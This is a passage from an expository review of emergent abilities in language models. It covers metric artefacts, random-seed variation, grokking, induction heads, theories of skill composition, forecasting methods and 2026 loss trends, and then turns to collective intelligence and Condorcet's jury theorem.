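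On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which means the model assigns a typical probability of about 11 per cent to the token that actually comes next. Two of the four were sets of school mathematics problems. The others were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese.

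If an ability appears only below a certain loss, it appears only above a certain model size, even if loss falls smoothly as models grow. With a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is roughly *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*a*, where *L*∞ is the part that no increase in size can remove and *N*₀ and *a* are positive constants. An ability that requires a loss below *η* therefore appears only in models with more than *N*₀(*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*a*) parameters.

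To answer the measurement objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, was harder to interpret because it improved even before the loss reached 2.2. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question scores 1.5 on average if it puts all its confidence in one option at random, since it scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong. If it gives each option a probability of one quarter, it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, so it can halve its error without learning anything about the answer. The tested models did no better than 0.75 until they passed the threshold. A smooth curve can therefore mislead too, because a model that is only becoming more cautious can look as if it is starting to gain an ability.

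This is the best direct evidence against the view that metrics explain all the sudden jumps, but it covers only two exams. Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems, where a model got credit only for a correct final answer. Scores also climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2. That threshold does not apply to models in general, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on other tasks.

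In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) suggest that the sudden jump in MMLU scores largely reflects models learning to answer multiple-choice questions. They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and confirmed that the jump remains under the Brier score. But when they stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, scores rose much more smoothly. The smaller models apparently had some of the knowledge but could not show it in multiple-choice format.

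The researchers also gave older models extra training on multiple-choice questions from other exams. Without it, scores on MMLU began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. The threshold appeared on any metric, but it did not mark a fixed amount of computing power needed to learn history or law. Format can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues included a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, and scores on it improved from the beginning. They suspected that its questions were easier.

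Evidence from other settings is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. How well the models learned the biographies changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies in the mixture, even when the researchers measured it by loss. By contrast, Sun and Wang examined two collections of public models, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, their method averages over models from many developers, so jumps at different sizes could look gradual when combined.

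### Chance in training

Most of the graphs in this debate show only one model at each size. Developers start training with random parameters and present the text in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and two models that differ only in their seeds can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues examined how much this matters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training the same model many times with different seeds.

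In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each from a different random seed. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on luck.

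Suppose a successful model scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores zero, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. A single run at each size might well give scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90. The averages over many runs would be 18, 36, 54 and 72, and both sets of scores describe the same models accurately.

The clusters persisted on smoother measures. For addition, Zhao and colleagues used the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous counterpart to exact match. In a second experiment, they replaced the final layers of two of Alibaba's Qwen models with random values 80 times and retrained each version on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, versions of the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, split into a group that rarely gave valid answers to MMLU questions and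 a group that scored at or above chance. The split also appeared in the loss and was too pronounced to be a sampling accident. All versions of the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored at about chance or better.

One change in the addition experiment was abrupt across the whole population of models. No model with one or two layers succeeded, whatever its seed, but some with three layers did. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most models succeeded only at a considerably larger size, which is where a graph of typical performance would show a breakthrough. So a task can have a minimum model size, but a graph with one model per size may put it in the wrong place.

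These were small or partly retrained models, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary practice by studying Pythia, a public set of language models. Pythia includes ten models trained from different random seeds at each of several sizes, with copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. The models that succeeded learned it at widely different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average.

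In each run that the researchers traced in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Exact-match scoring cannot explain this jump, because probability is a continuous measure. However, each jump happened while one model was training, whereas Wei and colleagues described jumps between finished models of different sizes. The two kinds of jump are connected. If each model learns a skill suddenly, at a random moment that tends to come earlier in larger models, then a larger share of large models will have the skill when training ends. That share can grow smoothly with model size even though each model learns the skill suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues mostly used a single prompt for each task, so their results concern narrow skills, and a broad exam that draws on thousands of these could improve gradually.

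Other studies have also found sudden changes during training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits a model's loss into components and groups examples whose components change together. Some groups, such as sentences in which "to" or "from" follows the first clause, showed sudden changes that were not visible in the ordinary loss curve for the same examples. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes abrupt switches in both directions on a specially designed set of tests, even when the score was the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, but stable results on ten common datasets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect a change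 in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Unpredictable to whom, and trained for what?

Most of the attention has gone to how sharply abilities appear, but a smooth curve drawn afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted them. In principle, Schaeffer and colleagues' formula could predict a large model's exact-match score if researchers measured accuracy per token in small models, extended the trend, and converted the result. Wei objected that nobody had shown convincingly that this worked, and that some abilities had surprised researchers who had tested models with half as much computing power. Later forecasting methods have to be judged by how well they predict the performance of models that have not yet been trained.

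The results on random seeds suggest that the outcome of a single training run may be unpredictable near the size at which an ability appears, even to someone who knows exactly how the odds change with size. The odds themselves may still be predictable. A developer who trains one very large model needs to know the chance that it will have a dangerous ability, and a forecast of the average score could fail to show that chance.

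Researchers can also be surprised that a model has an ability at all, not just by how strong the ability is. Wei and colleagues could plot arithmetic and exam scores because someone had written the tests, but they pointed out that nobody knows the full range of tasks that a model can perform. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, there is no scaling curve from which to predict it, even if it would have improved smoothly with scale.

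The claim that nobody trained the models for these tasks is the closest to the idea of unintended intelligence, but it has two possible meanings. It could mean that no developer aimed for the ability, which is plausible for many of the abilities on the 2022 list. It could also mean that the training data contained nothing like the task, which is much harder to believe of arithmetic, translation or exam questions, since web text contains all of them. A model can learn to add from thousands of sums on web pages even though its developers never specified that ability.

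Even the first meaning often doesn't apply to more recent models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that in late 2023 developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining, or choosing the mixture of text according to benchmark results. With equal computing power, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The difference almost disappeared after the researchers gave all the models the same practice material for each test, so much of the apparent gain had come from preparation for that kind of test.

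A score can therefore rise sharply even when developers deliberately trained the model for that ability, and an ability that nobody aimed for can develop gradually. Neither pattern alone meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence.

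## Why an ability can appear suddenly, and whether it can be forecast

The choice of metric does not explain every abrupt change during training. Researchers have explained a few of these changes by training small networks on simple tasks and working out what the parameters do. In several cases the ability had been developing for a long time before any test score changed, so it may be possible to detect such abilities early.

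### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues reported an extreme delay. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from zero after 96. The network trained on half of the table and got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but it had only memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking", after a science-fiction novel's word for understanding something completely.

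Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens during the delay in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs of numbers. It too memorised its training pairs long before it could add new ones. The method it eventually learned treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. To add *a* and *b*, the network does roughly the following:

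1. It turns each number into an angle, *wa* or *wb*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 only if *c* is correct.

With a single value of *k*, two wrong answers always score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network used five values of *k* and added up the scores. This separates the correct answer more clearly, because a wrong answer that scores high with one value scores lower with others, while the correct answer gets the maximum score with all five.

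Once they knew the method, the researchers could measure how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. The network memorised its training pairs in roughly the first 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circular method grew steadily, but performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped in a final stage, ending at about pass 14,000, when the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering. Weight decay removed those answers by constantly pulling every parameter towards zero, which favours methods that work with small parameters.

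The ability therefore grew gradually, although the test score jumped. But Nanda and colleagues could build their measure only because they had already worked out how a trained network did the task. Their measure would not help forecast an ability whose mechanism nobody knows. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that modest changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different method for the same sums, so a measure built for one method could miss the other.

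*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that memorising takes larger parameters with every extra example, whereas a general method needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical amount of data, the general method needs smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. If so, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples. The researchers tested this prediction, and the networks did lose the ability to generalise.

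Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they can't be expected to behave exactly like a network that rereads one table thousands of times. *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) nevertheless reported a similar sequence in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model went from memorisation to generalisation at different times for different groups of examples, which would tend to smooth out the overall curve.

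Parity problems, like memorisation, can conceal progress. The lamp that lights up when two coins land differently is the smallest example. In a larger one, a network is given the results of 50 coin tosses and must predict whether the number of heads among a particular three is odd or even, without being told which three matter. Knowing how two of the three landed gives no information about the answer, so no scoring method can give credit for identifying only two. Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that a network's loss on such problems stays flat for a long time and then drops. During the flat period, the parameters attached to the relevant inputs slowly diverge from the rest.

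*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines periods in the training of small transformers when the loss stays nearly flat. During these periods, the models had already found part of the solution and tended to repeat themselves in their output. Meanwhile, their attention, which determines which parts of the input they draw on, was slowly approaching the right pattern. Altering the attention directly changed the length of the plateau. This suggests that the hidden progress controlled when the loss dropped, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation. The researchers also saw the repetition early in the training of two public families of language models.

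### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models is in their ability to predict repeated text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalgleish" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again, "Dalgleish" is a good guess for the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the mechanism behind such guesses in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It uses two attention heads, which are transformer components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first head, in an earlier layer, attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called the induction head, is in a later layer. It finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token and raises the probability that this earlier token comes next.

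The mechanism does nothing useful until both heads work. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th, to measure how much it gained from the text in between. Early in training the gain was less than 0.15. After the model had processed a few billion tokens, the gain rose quickly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 50 per cent higher late in a passage than near its start. Induction heads formed during this rise, and the change caused a visible bump in the ordinary loss curve.

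One-layer models never went through this change, as the explanation predicts, because they have no second layer to hold the induction head. When the researchers altered the design so that each token carried information about its predecessor from the start, one-layer models showed the change too. This is strong evidence that induction heads cause the change in small models, but the evidence for larger models was mostly that the two happened together.

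Later work has narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different kinds of head in twelve language models and measured how well the models could still pick up a task from a few examples. The heads that represent the task mattered most, especially in larger models. Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction heads may be a stage on the way to the ability rather than its final mechanism. They still come closer to Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence than a test score does, because one internal mechanism explains behaviour on many texts.

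In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues asked why the change is abrupt. They fixed parts of a small network in their finished state and watched how the rest developed. The sudden change depended on three smaller processes, all of which had to be in place before the whole mechanism worked.

### Tasks that need several skills

The same explanation may apply to much larger abilities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a language model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the usefulness of skills falls off as a power law, total loss also falls as a power law, even though the model learns each skill in a single step.

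Suppose, for example, that each prediction requires exactly one skill, and that the *k*th most common skill is required for a share 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of all predictions. The most common skill is then required for half of them, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth. After a model has learned the *n* most common skills, it still gets 1/(*n* + 1) of predictions wrong. Now suppose that a task requires five skills together, those ranked 12, 25, 31, 50 and 70.

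| Skills learned | Predictions still wrong | Skills learned that the task needs | Can the model do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 of 5 | No |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1 of 5 | No |
| 40 | 2.4% | 3 of 5 | No |
| 80 | 1.2% | 5 of 5 | Yes |

The error rate roughly halves from each row to the next, including the last. Skill number 70, which completes the set, affects only about one prediction in 5,000, so learning it would not noticeably change the overall loss. A tester who knew the five skills could test for each separately and anticipate the ability, but one who knew only the finished task would see failure and then success.

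Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an artificial set of many parity problems, some much more common than others. The network learned each problem abruptly, while its average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped sharply as the models grew, but the loss on others declined gradually, perhaps because predicting them draws on several skills. Nobody has a list of a language model's skills, so the theory's central assumption is difficult to test directly.

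Arora and Goyal (2023) reached a related conclusion in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* without assuming that a model learns each skill in a single step. They supposed that each piece of text draws on a random combination of skills, and linked a model's loss to its errors on questions about the text. They showed that halving the part of the loss that training can remove makes a model as good at combinations of 2*k* skills as it had been at combinations of *k*. In a simplified version, if each skill fails 4 per cent of the time, a task that needs two skills succeeds about 92 per cent of the time. If the failure rate falls to 2 per cent, a task that needs four skills succeeds about as often.

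Their argument also bears on whether a model's abilities merely come from similar examples in its training text. A thousand skills can form about 8 trillion different combinations of five. No training text could include more than a small fraction of them, so a model that handles most random combinations must be combining the skills itself. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues tested this by asking models to write a few sentences on a random topic that illustrated several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor or a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 combined five skills often enough that they thought it was unlikely to be copying. Nobody had specified this ability for each combination, though the training text had plenty of examples of each skill alone.

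Another mechanism comes from network theory. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained transformers on an invented language with rules about which things could have which properties. The models saw only some of the permitted pairs. The researchers compared learning to join up these pairs with percolation, the sudden formation of one large connected cluster as someone adds random links to a network. With 400 things and 100 properties there are 40,000 possible pairs, and a large cluster begins to form once about 200 random ones are linked. After that, a few more links can connect a great deal, whereas each earlier link connected very little. The comparison helped the researchers predict how the point of sudden improvement would shift when they changed the language's structure.

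Each of these theories can explain a sudden improvement, so the improvement alone is not enough to identify its cause. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep-learning theory, Zhao (2026) warns that several incompatible idealised models may fit the same phenomenon, and that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without explaining its cause.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

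Forecasting is easiest when small models already succeed now and then, because forecasters can extend the trend in those models' results. If small models do no better than guessing, there is no trend to extend. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was accurate. The report also describes a test on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

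Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a way round this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had shown that practice questions make MMLU scores start to rise in much weaker models, and Snell and colleagues turned the same kind of shift into a forecasting method:

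1. They took models too weak to do the task and fine-tuned copies of each on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, they found the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise. With more examples, the rise began in weaker models.
3. They fitted a formula for how that point moves with the number of examples.
4. They extended the formula back to the case of no fine-tuning, where the model sees only a few examples in its prompt. This gave the loss at which an ordinary model should gain the ability.

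They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the ability: MMLU, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and tests of common sense and grammar. In the best cases, they could predict the ability from models trained with only a quarter of the computing power used for the first model to show it. If a developer divides extra computing power equally between model size and data, as is common, four times the power means a model twice as large trained on twice as much text. The method therefore gives a developer some warning within a series of models, but over a much smaller range than the thousandfold one in OpenAI's programming forecast.

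The method also requires someone to name the ability and collect examples of it. For a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, the examples themselves might be hazardous. The method gives a threshold for a typical training run, but the results on random seeds suggest that individual runs near a threshold can differ widely.

Other recent work forecasts from ordinary scores. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) grouped test questions by how scores on them change with scale, forecast scores for the groups that followed a regular trend, and used those forecasts to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. For a model with 70 billion parameters, its predictions for eight benchmarks were off by about one and a half percentage points on average. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier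 results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely. Together these results suggest that developers can forecast familiar benchmarks fairly well after checking that scores on them follow a regular trend, but that forecasts for an unfamiliar task deserve little trust.

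### Faster progress over time is not a jump with scale

Outsiders rarely see how the leading models' performance changes with size or computing power. They usually see only scores by release date. A graph of those scores can bend sharply even if the relationship between scale and performance hasn't changed. Suppose that loss follows a smooth power law in computing power, and that a developer normally triples its computing power every year. If it increases it thirtyfold in one year instead, it will make about three years' normal progress in that year. The curve will bend when plotted against time but stay smooth when plotted against computing power. Better training methods can also make the curve bend over time.

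The research group Epoch AI looked for such bends in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
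- an index built from several sets of mathematics problems;
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, relative to a straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well on individual measures, so the data do not establish an exact growth rate.

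WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI thinks developers had not trained models for these conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Developers had deliberately tried to improve models in both areas, so the acceleration is poor evidence of unintended abilities. It also may not extend to work that is harder to check.

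Epoch AI based its mathematics index on a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between an AI model's ability *θ* and a question's difficulty *b*. In the simplest form the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))), so gaps of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to chances of 50, 73 and 88 per cent. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that nothing guarantees that equal steps on this scale are equal amounts of mathematical ability. It adds that ECI and the time horizon may both show a speed-up in 2024 because they share a flaw, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the speed-up is real.

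An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of comments that continued long after that year, splits ECI by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it doubled too. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The data are sparse, but the pattern fits the spread of a training method better than it fits a threshold that every model crosses at a certain size.

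### The loss record of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. That makes loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, a natural measure of progress. A summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

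Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's report on METR's work, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten times. If computing power had grown at a steady rate and the methods had stayed the same, the yearly falls would have kept shrinking under a power law, so something besides ordinary scaling must have changed.

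One possible explanation for a sudden jump in ability is a backlog of improvements. The forum commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements at once and then use its spare computing power for several increases in scale. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

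The earlier part of the record supports this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Any recovery after such a long stall would look steep by comparison, whatever its cause. Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that the figures may not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI divided text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small.

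A backlog explains the timing without a sudden change in the effect of scale. It does not rule out other causes, such as AI systems speeding up research. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need a plot of loss against computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also wished OpenAI had published one. If models from before and after February 2026 lay on the same curve, more computing power would account for the acceleration. If the later models had a lower loss for the same computing power, better methods or data would have to account for the difference.

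### Gains that loss does not show

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. The figures in the table come from oaoage's Japanese summary of the article, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which pairs the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index.

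| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed all of these gains.

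Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the improvement in 19 reasoning models with public parameters is not reflected in pretraining loss. At constant loss, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent) was not reflected in loss. Measuring loss on code or on other text gave similar results. The estimate may not apply to the leading private models, which have different training budgets and methods.

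In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's loss fell sharply, but METR's researchers found no matching bend in ECI or in METR's own index, according to Techkoll. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that makes better use of its written reasoning could then score higher with almost no change in loss, and a company's progress could shift between lowering loss and using outputs better. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had never flattened out as OpenAI's had.

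Loss is still the quantity that developers can predict best, and Pachocki has used it to forecast abilities. overfeed.news reports that he expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one half. The summary names no particular ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked on seeing OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

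## When a group is more intelligent than its members

Nobody asks whether a language model is more intelligent than its best parameter, because a parameter cannot solve anything alone. The members of a committee or an ant colony can, so researchers can give the same problem to the group and to its members. What counts as success still depends on the standard. A group might do:

- better than its average member;
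- better than its best member;
- something that no member can do at all.

Suppose three students score 50, 60 and 90 per cent on an exam and then sit a similar one together. A joint score of 75 is higher than their average of 67, but the best student would have done better alone. A joint score of 95 is higher than any of their individual scores. But they could have reached it by using the answer of whoever knew each one, so it doesn't show that they solved any question that none of them could have solved alone.

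Under the strict standard for collective intelligence, a group must outperform its best member. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents on a social network, writes this as *g* > max *f*ᵢ, where *g* is the group's result and *f*ᵢ is what member *i* achieves alone. Researchers do not always test the standard they define. *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* defines collective intelligence as a group's ability to produce better solutions than its members could individually, but its main result is that groups beat the average individual on hard problems and not on easier ones.

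Groups also have more resources than individuals. Ten people working for an hour use ten hours of labour, and one person given ten hours might do just as well. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore propose dividing a group's performance by the best that a single agent can achieve with the same total resources. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a gain from working together. Animal researchers use a similar control. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* compares real groups of these monkeys with "virtual groups", made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups solved more problems and solved them faster, mainly because the animals kept trying for longer, especially after a companion had succeeded, rather than because they reasoned better.

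### Majority votes

The oldest mathematical argument that a group can judge better than its members is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List, Elsholtz and Seeley, 2009) states it for jurors who each have the same chance of being right, above 50% but below 100%. If their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

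For an odd number *n* of voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

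Because these voters are equally reliable, a group that beats the average voter also beats the best one. If their reliability differs, a group can beat the average voter without beating the best. Suppose one of the 11 voters is right 90 per cent of the time and the other ten 60 per cent. The majority is then right about 81 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide, provided it knows who the expert is. The theorem also implies that majority voting makes a group less reliable than its members when each is wrong more often than right. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

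Independence matters even more than the number of voters. Suppose that some of the 101 voters copy a single newspaper, which is also right 60 per cent of the time, while the rest judge for themselves. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority is right less often.

| Voters who copy the newspaper | How often the majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
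| 50 | 60% |

If 20 of the 101 voters copy the same newspaper, the group does slightly worse than 11 independent voters. If 50 copy it, the group does no better than one person, because the newspaper's choice wins whenever at least one of the other 51 voters agrees with it, which is almost always.

Condorcet's voters do not exchange information before they vote, so the gain comes entirely from a counting rule that someone chose. The theorem also covers only a single yes-or-no question, and majority judgments on several connected questions can contradict each other.

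### Averages and diversity

For numerical estimates, the political scientist Scott Page popularised an exact identity in *The Difference* (2007):

collective squared error = average individual squared error − diversity.

The collective estimate is the average of the guesses. Diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from that collective estimate.

Suppose three people guess 90, 110 and 130 when the truth is 100. Their average is 110, so the collective squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average about 367. The guesses are 20, 0 and 20 away from 110, so diversity is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267. Subtracting 267 from 367 gives 100, the collective squared error.

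Since diversity can't be negative, the collective estimate is never worse than the average member by this measure, but the identity doesn't guarantee that the group will beat its best members. Here the group is off by 10, and so are the people who guessed 90 and 110, so the group only ties with its best members. If the guesses had been 80, 90 and 130, the errors would have cancelled out, and the average would have been exactly right and closer than any individual guess.

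Under the identity, making a group more diverse improves its collective estimate only if diversity rises by more than the average individual squared error. If the member who guessed 130 guesses 190 instead, diversity increases sevenfold, to about 1,867, but the average individual squared error rises to about 2,767, so the collective squared error rises from 100 to 900. Market prices can also combine many people's information, though through trade rather than simple averaging.

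### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Page had made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, each of 2,000 positions around a ring has a random value between 0 and 100, and the task is to find a high value. Each solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which it tries in a fixed order. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 looks three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries seven places, and so on. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

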